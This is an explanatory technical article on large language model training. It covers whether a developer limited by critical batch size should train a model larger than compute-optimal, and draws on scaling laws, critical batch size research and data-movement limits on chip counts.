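# Training models larger than compute-optimal to use more chips when batch size is the limit

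## Why a training run can have more chips than it can use

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of text through it on specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips for months.

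Up to a point, a developer with twice as many chips can finish a training run in half the time, or train a much better model in the same time. Beyond that point, adding chips to the run as designed doesn't help, and the developer has to redesign the run or use the extra chips elsewhere. One possible redesign is to train a model larger than the compute-optimal size.

### Parameters, tokens, batches and steps

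A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and N is how many it has. Tokens are the words or fragments of words that make up the text, and D is the number of tokens that the chips process over the whole run. The loss, L, is the average penalty per token for the model's predictions. The penalty is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better.

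In each training step, the chips process a batch of B tokens and compute the gradient, which is how a small change in each parameter would change the loss on that batch. They then use the gradient to update all the parameters once. After S steps, the run has used D = BS tokens. Chips can process the tokens in a batch in parallel, but the steps have to run one after another because each starts from the parameters produced by the previous step.

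Training compute, C, counts the arithmetic operations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, go through the count. Nearly all the work is matrix multiplication. On the way forward through the model, each token costs one multiplication and one addition per parameter. On the way back, when the chips compute the gradient, every matrix multiplication turns into two of the same size (one for the gradient of the parameters, one to carry the error back to the layer before). That makes three multiply-and-add pairs, or six operations, per parameter per token:

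C = 6ND = 6NBS

The formula ignores some smaller computations, such as the direct comparisons between tokens in the model's attention layers. In mixture-of-experts models, a small router sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, so N in the formula has to mean active parameters, the ones that a given token passes through. For example, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.2 trillion total parameters and 58.4 billion active ones.

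### The best split between parameters and tokens

A given amount of compute can pay for a big model trained briefly or a small one trained at length. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to find the best mix. In one set of runs they held compute at each of nine levels and varied N. The final loss traced a valley every time, with models that were too small on one side and models that were too large on the other. They also fitted a formula to their results, the loss law:

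L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss.

The bottom of the valley takes a little calculus. With C fixed, the product ND is fixed too, so raising N by one per cent means cutting D by one per cent. The parameter term then shrinks by about α per cent of itself and the token term grows by about β per cent of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel:

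α · a/N^α = β · b/D^β

Solving this together with C = 6ND gives a best N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and a best D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). The fitted values of α and β are close, so both exponents are near one half, and a run with four times the compute should use roughly twice the parameters and twice the tokens.

The constants needed a correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and found that the first fit had stopped before it converged. Their own fit is

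L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and its best split lies near 20 tokens per parameter. A run at that ratio is compute-optimal. A model with fewer tokens per parameter is undertrained, and one with more is overtrained.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule on two large models trained with about the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, barely one token per parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. Under the corrected law, Gopher's parameter term is 0.050 and its token term is 0.132, which means it had too many parameters and too little training text for its compute. Chinchilla's terms are nearly equal, at 0.081 and 0.075.

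The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original parameter counts can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2% for a single model, but the best ratio stays near 20 under all three. The scaling law is less reliable away from the best ratio, which is where a deliberately oversized model sits. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs from their fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because the formula describes them badly.

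A more general objection is that the law adds its terms, so an extra parameter lowers the loss by the same amount however much text the model trains on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on two large grids of runs and found that raising both parameters and tokens lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains would suggest. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power k, where k = 1 gives the ordinary law. On their grids, k is between 0.31 and 0.45. On the original Chinchilla data and a set of runs on computer code, it is 0.77 to 0.90, much closer to the ordinary law. When they used low-compute runs to predict high-compute runs with 1.8 to 7 tokens per parameter, the ordinary law missed by 1.5% on average and theirs by 0.45%. An error of 1.5% matters because the corrected law puts the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla only 1.3% apart. If the interaction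 is real, an additive law fitted mostly to balanced runs will tend to predict too low a loss for undertrained ones.

### The critical batch size

The batch size limits how many chips can work on a run. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all text, and an estimate from few tokens is mostly noise. Averaging over more tokens reduces the noise, so each step can be larger and in a better direction, and the run needs fewer steps. Once the noise is small, any two batches give almost the same gradient, so doubling the batch doubles the computation per step but barely improves the step.

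McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put numbers on this. They approximate the loss near the current parameters by a quadratic curve and ask how much one step can achieve. The answer is the progress of a noise-free step divided by 1 + Bnoise/B, where Bnoise measures the gradient's noise relative to its size. Averaging over a whole run leads to a trade-off between the steps and the tokens that a given model needs to reach a given loss:

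(S/Smin − 1)(D/Dmin − 1) = 1

Here Smin is the number of steps that the run would need with an unlimited batch, and Dmin is the number of tokens that it would need with a very small one. The critical batch size is their ratio, Bcrit = Dmin/Smin. Substituting D = BS and solving gives

D = Dmin(1 + B/Bcrit) and S = Smin(1 + Bcrit/B)

In the table below, effective tokens are the number of tokens needed to reach the same loss at a small, efficient batch size. On this curve, that number equals Dmin.

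| Batch size | Tokens to reach the loss | Steps to reach the loss | Steps saved against the first row | Effective tokens as a share of tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × Bcrit | 1.1 × Dmin | 11 × Smin | – | 91% |
| 1 × Bcrit | 2 × Dmin | 2 × Smin | 82% | 50% |
| 10 × Bcrit | 11 × Dmin | 1.1 × Smin | 90% | 9% |

From the first row to the second, a tenfold larger batch cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5.5 and uses 1.8 times as many tokens. The next tenfold increase cuts the steps by a factor of only 1.8 and uses 5.5 times as many tokens. The returns from a larger batch diminish gradually on both sides of the critical size.

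McCandlish and colleagues tested the curve on image classifiers, image generators, a small language model, Atari games and the game Dota 2, retuning the learning rate (the step size) for each batch size. The curve fitted most of these well, and the measured noise predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. That accuracy is decent for predictions that ranged from 20 images to over 10 million game observations, but rather loose for planning an expensive run. Their language model was a single-layer network of an older design, so applying the curve to a modern model is an extrapolation that needs separate evidence.

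Some of that evidence is hard to reconcile with this curve. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out that the curve makes the smallest possible batch the most token-efficient. But in runs with AdamW, the usual method for updating the parameters, the best batch size is well above that and grows roughly as D^0.57. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters with a constant learning rate, as in the long middle phase of many current runs. Small batches did better at first, but large ones later overtook them at equal tokens. Some of this reversal may come from using the same learning rate for every batch size, since the 2018 theory assumes the rate is tuned separately for each.

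Both objections matter mainly at small batch sizes, but a developer with too many chips is concerned with large ones. At large batch sizes, Zhou and colleagues' formula still has the same kind of steep trade-off, and Schaipp's alternative law also reproduces the diminishing returns.

Papers also define the "critical" batch size differently, so a batch can be below one paper's critical size and above another's. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) uses the term for the size above which the best achievable loss gets significantly worse. With 10.4 billion training tokens, its loss changed by no more than 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by no more than 0.004 at 2 million, so all of these sizes count as below critical.

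### How chips share a step

Developers have four standard ways to split the work of a training step across chips, and large runs combine several of them. In data parallelism, groups of chips run the same model on different parts of the batch, then add up their gradients before the update. Tensor parallelism cuts the individual matrices inside a layer into blocks, and the chips that hold the blocks have to exchange partial results within every layer. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. The layers have to run in order, so developers split the batch into microbatches and feed them through one after another to keep every stage busy. Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts. Tao and colleagues use three of these methods to train a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on 512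 GPUs. They split the experts eight ways and the layers into eight stages, and the remaining factor of eight comes from copies working on different data. They skip tensor parallelism because each expert fits on a single chip.

Developers first use extra chips to divide each training step more finely, so that it finishes sooner and more steps fit before the deadline. This stops working because finer pieces involve less arithmetic for each byte that a chip has to move. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, can do about 299 multiply-and-add pairs in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory. Square matrices of 8-bit numbers need to be about 900 entries on a side to keep it busy. Each chip also has to exchange more data with other chips as the division gets finer. If the model and the batch stay the same size, added chips eventually spend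 their time waiting for data.

### The choice

Suppose a developer has 100 days, and has already divided each step as finely as is useful, which brings it down to two seconds. The deadline then allows 4.3 million steps. Suppose also that the critical batch size is 4 million tokens and that the developer trains right at it. The run gets through 17 trillion tokens, and at 20 tokens per parameter that suits a model of about 860 billion parameters. C comes to 9 × 10^25 operations. At 858 trillion useful operations per second for each chip, the rate that Tao and colleagues measured on their largest production configuration, the run keeps about 12,000 chips busy. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

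Now the developer gets another 12,000 chips, perhaps by pooling chips that would have served several runs into one. The number of steps S stays fixed, so compute, C = 6NBS, can grow only through the batch size B and the model size N.

The first option is to double the batch to 8 million tokens. The run then processes 35 trillion tokens, but on the curve above the effective tokens rise only from 8.6 to 11.5 trillion, a gain of one third for twice the chips. Even an unlimited batch could do no more than double them. (This holds the critical size constant, although it shifts as the loss falls and the run grows.)

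The second option is to double the model to about 1.7 trillion parameters and keep the batch size the same. Each step then has twice as much arithmetic to spread over twice as many chips, so the run still ends on the same day with the same 17 trillion tokens. The model is undertrained, at ten tokens per parameter. This option also has a limit, because adding parameters doesn't remove the token term from the loss law.

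Or the developer can do neither, leave the run alone and use the new chips for other experiments or a second model.

Each of the first two options doubles C, so C cannot be used to rank them. A fairer measure is effective compute, the compute that a compute-optimal run would need to reach the same loss. By that measure, the larger model is better than the larger batch only if its extra parameters lower the loss more than the extra effective tokens would. The larger model also has to fit across the new chips without slowing each step. With a fixed deadline, slower steps would mean fewer steps and therefore fewer tokens, which the model is already short of.

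## How the critical batch size changes when parameters replace tokens

The developer with the 100-day deadline compared a larger batch with a larger model, assuming that the critical batch size stays at 4 million tokens. But the critical batch size varies between training runs. Training a larger model on fewer tokens may lower it, in which case a developer can add fewer chips than if it had stayed fixed.

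Researchers disagree about whether the critical batch size depends on the loss or on the number of training tokens. If it depends on the loss, any combination of parameters and tokens that reaches the same loss gives the same critical batch size. If it depends on tokens, the size of the model hardly matters. The two views are hard to tell apart in ordinary scaling, because a developer with more compute usually adds both parameters and tokens, and the loss falls as well. They predict different critical batch sizes when parameters and tokens vary independently.

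### The loss account

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They fitted the trade-off curve between steps and tokens at a range of losses and took the critical batch size to be Dmin/Smin, the size at which a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens. Their fit is

Bcrit = 2 × 10^8 / L^(1/0.21) tokens

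The exponent is about 4.8, so the critical batch size roughly doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. The formula gives 1.1 million tokens at a loss of 3 and 2.1 million at 2.6. Kaplan and colleagues left N out of the formula because the critical batch sizes of two models followed the same curve when plotted against loss, but two models are weak evidence that N has no effect.

The formula also uses the total loss, including the floor E that no model can get below. Kaplan and colleagues expected the critical batch size to rise sharply near the floor, but their models were too far above it to show where it was. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph instead use the reducible loss, which is the loss above E. Their argument comes from information theory. The closer a model is to the true distribution of text, the more samples it takes to tell the two apart, and that number grows in inverse proportion to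 the reducible loss. A batch that gives a useful gradient must at least be large enough to distinguish the model from a perfect one, so the critical batch size should also grow in inverse proportion to the reducible loss. In compute-optimal runs, the reducible loss falls roughly as C^(−1/6), where C is compute, so the critical batch size should grow roughly as C^(1/6) and doubling it should take about 64 times the compute. This result is derived from a conjecture, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph acknowledge.

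### The token account

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, set out to vary parameters and tokens separately. They trained models of five sizes, from 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on a public collection of web text. They held the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the weights, which let each run continue until it reached its target loss. They define the critical batch size as the largest at which a run needs no more than 1.2 times the tokens of an efficient small-batch run, a stricter definition than Kaplan's.

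When parameters (N) and tokens (D) increased together at about 20 tokens per parameter, the critical batch size grew as N^0.47. It grew about as fast when the model stayed at 302 million parameters and the tokens varied from 0.28 to 4 times the compute-optimal amount, with a fit of 22.91 · D^0.47 tokens. But when the tokens stayed at 3.07 billion and the model size varied, it grew only as N^0.087. By that fit, a model 14 times larger has a critical batch size 26% larger.

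The fixed-token comparison is the most useful one for a developer with surplus chips because it includes badly undertrained models, such as the 1.2-billion-parameter model, which had only 2.6 tokens per parameter. It also tests the loss account fairly, since a larger model reaches a lower loss on the same tokens. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, the loss falls by about 15% from the smallest model to the largest. With that drop, the critical batch size would grow by a factor of 2.2 under Kaplan's formula and 1.5 under the reducible-loss rule. Both are well above the fitted factor of 1.26, but the Chinchilla law comes from different text, so the comparison is rough.

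Zhang and colleagues also argue from theory that the critical batch size can't keep growing as a network widens. With suitable starting weights and learning rates, widening brings the whole course of training closer to a fixed limit, so past some width, further widening barely changes the result at any batch size. That seems right, but it doesn't favour the token account. The loss also stops improving past that width, so the loss account predicts no change either.

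Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, collected far more data, from about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, trained on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against tokens and used it to find how many tokens a run needs to reach a given loss. They then fitted the trade-off between steps and tokens and, like Kaplan and colleagues, took Dmin/Smin as the critical batch size. This gave 0.0471 · Dmin^0.462 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 96 · Dmin^0.462 tokens.

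To compare this with Zhang's law, Bergsma and colleagues converted between definitions. On the trade-off curve, a run needs 1.2 times the minimum tokens when its batch is one fifth of Dmin/Smin, so they multiplied Zhang's coefficient by five. The result was 19% above their own coefficient. The exponents, 0.47 and 0.462, nearly match, even though the two groups used different text, learning-rate schedules and sequence lengths. The agreement is a little less close when Bergsma and colleagues refit their law to all their points, including the larger runs, which gives an exponent mostly between 0.49 and 0.53.

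Their data also show that loss alone doesn't determine the critical batch size. Plotted against loss, the critical batch sizes for each model size fall roughly on a separate line, and these lines are parallel. At equal loss, a larger model has a smaller critical batch size because it reached that loss with fewer tokens. With data from only one model size, the critical batch size would appear to follow a simple law in the loss.

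Outside evidence also offers some support. BERT, a language model from 2018, trained on 85 billion tokens, for which Bergsma and colleagues' law gives a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens. In earlier experiments with LAMB, an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) built for large batches, BERT training got no faster when the batch size rose from 8.4 to 16.8 million tokens. Schaipp sees the same pattern in another set of runs, using a law with separate terms for steps and batch size, but that law assumes that neither term depends on the parameter count N.

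Together, these results are much better evidence than two models on one plot, and the token account is safer to plan with. The main gap in the evidence is undertrained models. None of Bergsma and colleagues' models has fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, so the evidence there comes mostly from Zhang's smaller set of runs.

### How the limit moves during a run

The critical batch size changes during a training run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it for two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B. They took checkpoints from different points in training and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They defined the critical batch size as the largest whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller sizes. It was near zero at the start, rose quickly, then levelled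 off at around 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The curves for the two models looked alike, which is further evidence that model size has little effect on the critical batch size.

Merrill and colleagues also computed the gradient noise scale, which McCandlish and colleagues used in 2018 to predict the critical batch size. It was several orders of magnitude lower than the measured critical batch size, and for the 7B model it didn't follow the same trend. This weakens Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's derivation, which treats the two quantities as equal.

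Because the limit starts low and rises, Merrill and colleagues tried batch warmup, which starts with a small batch and enlarges it during training. They trained OLMo 1B on 608 billion tokens, doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 sequences after 168 billion tokens and again to 4,096 after 503 billion. They then trained for another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero.

| Run | Final training loss | Steps saved |
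|---|---|---|
| 1,024 sequences throughout | 2.5486 | – |
| Batch warmup | 2.5433 | 43% |
| 4,096 sequences throughout | 2.5506 | 75% |

Warmup reached a slightly lower loss than the small batch with 43% fewer steps. The large batch had the highest loss, but it was only 0.002 above the small batch's and took three quarters fewer steps. A developer who is short of steps might well accept that tradeoff. It looks worse on the correct answers to a set of question-answering tests, where the large-batch model's loss was about 2% higher than the small-batch model's, and the warmup model's was just under 1% higher.

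Batch size warmup can leave chips idle, which the number of steps doesn't show. If the developer owns enough chips for the largest batch and can't make the steps any shorter, most of those chips have nothing to do while the batch is small. The average batch on this schedule is 44% of the final one, so more than half of the available chip time would go unused. To avoid this, the developer would need other work for the chips early in the run.

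### Two cases worked through

Suppose a developer starts from Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and always trains at the critical batch size.

In the first case, the developer uses four times the parameters and a quarter of the tokens, for the same compute, which gives a model much like Gopher. If the critical batch size depends on the number of tokens, it falls to 4^(−0.47), or 0.52, of its original value, and the number of steps, D/B, falls to 0.25/0.52 = 0.48. If it depends on the loss instead, it barely changes, because the corrected Chinchilla law predicts a loss of 1.974 before the change and 1.992 after it, a difference of only 1%. The number of steps then falls to almost a quarter of what it was.

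In the second case, the developer trains a model with four times Chinchilla's parameters on all 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes four times the compute. The table gives every figure as a multiple of Chinchilla's.

| Account | Batch size, 4N and D/4 | Steps, 4N and D/4 | Batch size, 4N and D | Steps, 4N and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.96 | 0.26 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
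| Reducible loss (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph) | 0.89 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Tokens (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first case matters to a developer who wants to finish sooner by swapping tokens for parameters. If the token account is right, the swap removes about half of the steps, and each step contains 2.1 times as much arithmetic to spread over chips, compared with nearly 4 times under the loss account. The developer could still cut the steps to a quarter by keeping the old batch size. But that batch is now too large for the run, so the effective tokens would fall to about 14% of the original number instead of the planned 25%.

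In the second case, the critical batch size stays the same under the token account, though Zhang's small exponent for model size would raise it by 13%. It rises by 8% to 25% under the loss account, which would let the developer use a slightly larger batch and fewer steps. Since it doesn't fall under either account, a developer who adds parameters and keeps the tokens and batch size fixed, as in the 100-day example, doesn't need to know which account is right.

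Increasing the batch size instead of the model size works better, though, if the critical batch size depends on the number of training tokens, D. A larger batch lets the run train on more tokens, which raises the critical batch size and partly offsets the lost efficiency. In the 100-day example, doubling the batch with a fixed limit raised the effective tokens by one third, from 8.6 to 11.5 trillion. If the limit grows as D^0.47, they rise by about half, to 13 trillion.

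### Whether newer optimizers raise the limit

Nearly all of these measurements used AdamW or its predecessor Adam, which scale the update of each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole so that it is about equally large in every direction. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) compared AdamW and Muon on models of up to 4 billion parameters and batches of up to 16 million tokens. AdamW needed more tokens than Muon to reach the same loss, and the ratio of AdamW's tokens to Muon's didn't shrink as the batch grew. It generally rose when the target loss was high and stayed level or rose when the target was low.

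If the ratio stays constant as batch size grows, Muon saves the same share of tokens at every batch size, and the two optimizers' curves have the same shape. Only a rising ratio would suggest that Muon has a higher critical batch size. This distinction matters less than it might seem to a developer who can only run a limited number of steps, because saving tokens at a given batch size also saves steps.

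Other measurements are weak evidence for a higher limit. In the experiments in *Muon* (2025), the ratio rose with batch size. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) defines the critical batch size as the one that reaches a target with the fewest total gradient computations. On a 320-million-parameter model, Muon's critical batch size was comparable to AdamW's or larger.

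Hypersphere optimization, which keeps the weights at a fixed overall size, may tolerate larger batches than AdamW. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, the loss changed by at most 0.004 as the batch grew to 2 million tokens. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model with AdamW on a similar amount of text, 12.1 billion tokens, and its loss rose by 0.029 as the batch grew from 0.5 to 2.1 million tokens. The models and the text differ, so the optimizer may not explain the whole gap.

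In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) retuned five optimizers separately at batch sizes from 128,000 to 2 million tokens, with 1.7 billion tokens per run. SOAP was best up to 1 million. At 2 million it dropped to third, 0.021 behind Shampoo, which also overtook Muon. A developer who picks an optimizer in small-batch tests may therefore pick the wrong one for a large batch. Dang and colleagues also tried 216 rules for adjusting a Muon setup to a larger batch in language modelling, and 648 in image classification. The best rule differed between the two, which is a problem for very large runs because they are too expensive to retune by trial and error.

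One of their experiments suggests that some of the penalty for large batches is avoidable. Partway through a run, they raised the batch size 16-fold but kept the small-batch updates in the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions in which the weights could move. Over the next 8% of training, this closed 35% to 59.5% of the gap in loss caused by the larger batch. Doing the same for 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%. This technique isn't a usable training method because it still needs the small-batch updates, but it shows that a few steep directions cause much of the penalty, and a future optimizer might handle them better.

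### How far frontier runs lie beyond the measurements

The 100-day run has 860 billion parameters and, at its assumed critical size of 4 million tokens, 8.6 trillion effective tokens. Published fits give very different critical sizes for such a run. Bergsma and colleagues' law gives 91 million tokens, and Zhang's, after conversion, gives 137 million. Kaplan's formula gives about 10 million at the loss that the corrected Chinchilla law predicts, although its constants depend on how the developer splits text into tokens. If the plateau that Merrill and colleagues saw holds for larger runs, the critical size is 17 million. It could be somewhat higher, because their definition allows almost no loss of efficiency.

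All of these estimates are extrapolations. Bergsma and colleagues compared batch sizes on runs of up to about 140 billion tokens, so 8.6 trillion is some 60 times more, and the model is more than 250 times larger than their largest. The main uncertainty is whether the power law continues to hold that far. The exact exponent matters much less, since using 0.526 instead of 0.462 adds only about 30% over that range. For OLMo 7B, the limit had stopped rising in the later checkpoints, after more than a trillion tokens, well beyond the range of the fitted laws. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether their curve is compatible with growth as the square root of the number of tokens.

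Whether the developer with surplus chips should train a larger model can depend on which extrapolation is used. If the critical batch size is 4 million tokens, the batch is already at its limit and a larger model is a serious option. If Bergsma and colleagues' law holds, the same run wastes only about 3% of its tokens, and doubling the batch to 8 million would nearly double the effective tokens. Batch size would then not limit the run, and the developer could use the surplus chips for a larger batch as long as there was enough text.

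## When a larger model can occupy more chips

In the 100-day example, the developer doubled the model and the number of chips, and each step still took two seconds. The step time stays the same only if the new chips can do the extra arithmetic while the old chips do theirs.

### Two extreme assumptions about time

Bergsma and colleagues calculated which models reach a loss of 2.6 with the least compute for a given training time. They compared five sizes, from 150 million to 2.1 billion parameters. They used a loss law fitted to their own runs to estimate how many tokens each size needs at a small, efficient batch size. The estimates ranged from about 600 tokens per parameter for the smallest model to 2 for the largest, and the compute-optimal ratio on their fit was 20.6 tokens per parameter. They then used their law for the critical batch size to calculate how many extra tokens each model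 would need at larger batch sizes. This gives a curve for each model, along which larger batches take less time but more compute. The frontier consists of the points on these curves that no other point beats on both time and compute.

Their main assumption is that training time is proportional to compute divided by batch size. Since C = 6NBS, time is proportional to N × S. The number of chips grows with the batch but not with the model, so a model twice as large takes twice as long per step, as they measured on their own hardware.

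Under this assumption, undertrained models are never on the frontier. They need more compute than a model at 20 tokens per parameter, which leaves less for a large batch, and their critical batch size is smaller because they train on fewer tokens. Overtrained models also need more compute, but their critical batch size is larger, so they are the best choice when time is short.

At the other extreme, training time is proportional only to the number of steps. This assumes that chips can do all the arithmetic for a token at once, so a larger model takes no longer per step. Large undertrained models are then the fastest to train, although they use more compute than a compute-optimal run.

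The table shows the two ends of the range, calculated from the token law in *Power Lines*. The last three rows are for a very large batch, where the number of steps approaches its minimum.

| | 150 million parameters | 2.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed at a small batch size | 90 billion | 4.2 billion |
| Compute at a small batch size | 8.1 × 10^19 | 5.3 × 10^19 |
| Critical batch size, in tokens | 11 million | 2.7 million |
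| Fewest possible steps | 8,200 | 1,600 |
| Relative time, if time follows compute divided by batch | 1 | 2.7 |
| Relative time, if time follows steps | 1 | 0.19 |

The larger model needs about a fifth as many steps as the smaller one but has 14 times as many parameters. It finishes first if each of its steps takes less than 5.2 times as long.

Most of this frontier is calculated, and the undertrained end is extrapolated, since every model used in the fits had at least 20 tokens per parameter. Bergsma and colleagues did check one comparison with real runs at large batch sizes, and a 266-million-parameter model with 80 tokens per parameter beat a 610-million-parameter model with 20 on both compute and time. But they measured time as compute divided by batch size. At equal batch sizes, the smaller model takes 1.7 times as many steps, so the larger model would finish first on a cluster that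 can split it without slowing down.

Their calculation also shows that a model trained with a large batch can be undertrained even when its token count looks sufficient. A run at its critical batch size that stops at 20 tokens per parameter gets only 10 effective tokens per parameter. The 100-day run is already at 10 before the developer adds any parameters, and doubling the model's size reduces that to five.

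Real clusters lie between the two extremes. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a companion article to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper, gives the example of Falcon-180B, a 180-billion-parameter model trained on 4,096 GPUs. Its developers ran 64 copies of the model on different data, each spread over 64 GPUs, with eight pipeline stages and every matrix split eight ways. With twice as many chips, they could have doubled the model's size and spread each copy over 128 GPUs. Whether each training step would still have taken the same time depends on where the extra parameters go.

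### How many chips one step can use

A model's depth is its number of layers. Its width is how many numbers represent each token as it passes through the layers. The size of each layer's matrices grows with the square of the width, so the number of parameters is roughly proportional to depth times width squared.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph ask how far a developer can divide a training step among chips before data movement limits its speed. Each chip multiplies a block of a layer's matrix by a slice of the batch. For a given amount of arithmetic, it moves the least data when the block's two sides and the slice are all about equally long. Below a certain block or slice size, the chip sits idle while data arrives from its memory or the network.

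Extra width allows more blocks per layer, and a larger batch allows more slices. Extra depth allows more pipeline stages, but each stage needs a steady supply of microbatches. The best schedule that they consider needs about two microbatches per stage to keep every chip busy. A batch contains only so many slices of the minimum size, so with ten times as many stages, the developer can run only a tenth as many copies of the model. The number of layers therefore cancels out of their formula for the largest number of chips that a dense model can use efficiently:

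chips = (B / 2b′) × (M / d′²)

Here M is the number of entries in one of a layer's main matrices, d′ is the shortest efficient side of a block, and b′ is the smallest efficient slice of the batch, in tokens.

If the developer doubles M by making the model wider, the step can use twice as many chips and take the same time, because each chip still handles a block of the same size and exchanges the same amount of data. If the developer doubles the number of layers instead, the step can't use more chips and takes twice as long. The shortest efficient step is therefore proportional to depth and doesn't depend on width.

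Slower links between servers can make it harder to split a matrix over more chips. Chips that share a matrix exchange results so often that developers usually keep them inside one server, where links are fast. In an example configuration from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, each GPU exchanges 600 gigabytes per second within its group of eight and 50 with the rest of the cluster. Splitting a wider matrix over 16 GPUs would put some of the traffic on the slower links.

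They allow for this by treating a whole eight-GPU server as one chip. For H100 servers on an ordinary network, d′ is 26,400 and b′ is 591. With Nvidia's faster links between servers, d′ drops to 5,900, so each matrix can be cut into about 20 times as many blocks.

In the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, the number of layers tends to grow as N^0.27, which gives about 150 layers at 860 billion parameters. By the formula, the 100-day run could efficiently use about 110,000 H100s even on the ordinary network, instead of the example's 12,000, and a step would take just under 0.2 seconds instead of two seconds.

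If the formula is right, a developer in this position doesn't need a larger model to use another 12,000 chips. The chips could shorten each step instead, leaving time for more steps, so the run could train on more text without a larger batch. But the formula assumes chips that never fail and always run at full speed, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect real clusters to do worse. A developer would have to measure how much adding chips still speeds up the existing model. If doubling them nearly halves the step time, it's too early to enlarge the model just to use more chips.

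### The latency limit and the size thresholds

Even with unlimited chips, a step takes some minimum time, because every operation has a short fixed delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count two matrix multiplications per layer on the way forward and two on the way back, all of which have to happen in order. A step is possible only if

4 × layers × latency ≤ time per step

The minimum measured time for one multiplication on an A100, Nvidia's chip before the H100, is about 4.5 microseconds. Allowing about the same for the network brings the total to 9 microseconds per multiplication, which makes the shortest possible step 5.4 milliseconds for a model with 150 layers. Two-second steps are nearly 400 times longer, so latency doesn't limit the 100-day run.

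The limit on batch size becomes a problem in much larger runs. A compute-optimal model with more parameters needs more tokens and, unless the batch grows as fast, more steps. Each step then has to be shorter to meet the same deadline. Epoch AI calculates that with three months of training, 120 layers and batches of 4 million tokens, the largest compute-optimal model that could be trained on any number of chips has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10^31 operations.

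Efficiency falls long before that point. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's full simulation of H100 clusters, each chip's useful speed drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain when the training run reaches about 2 × 10^28 operations, which corresponds to a dense model with around 15 trillion parameters. Extra chips still speed up a run above this threshold, but each one adds less.

Better hardware would raise the threshold. Cutting every delay tenfold would raise it to 1 × 10^29, and connecting all the chips with the fast links now used inside servers would raise it to 4 × 10^29. Doing both would raise it much further, to 5 × 10^31, because the other bottleneck mostly limits the gain from either change alone.

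All these thresholds come from a theoretical model, since testing them would take millions of GPUs, and they are very sensitive to the model's assumptions. The achievable compute grows with the square of batch size divided by depth, and with the fourth power of 1/d′. The main simulation assumes that the critical batch size grows as C^(1/6), which roughly cancels the growth in depth. With the faster growth that Zhang and colleagues measured, Epoch AI finds that efficiency starts to fall at about 3 × 10^30 instead of 2 × 10^28. By coincidence, the paper gives the same 3 × 10^30 threshold for the case where latency is the only obstacle and batches grow slowly. If the critical batch size grew as C^0.33, the threshold would be 3 × 10^33, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic.

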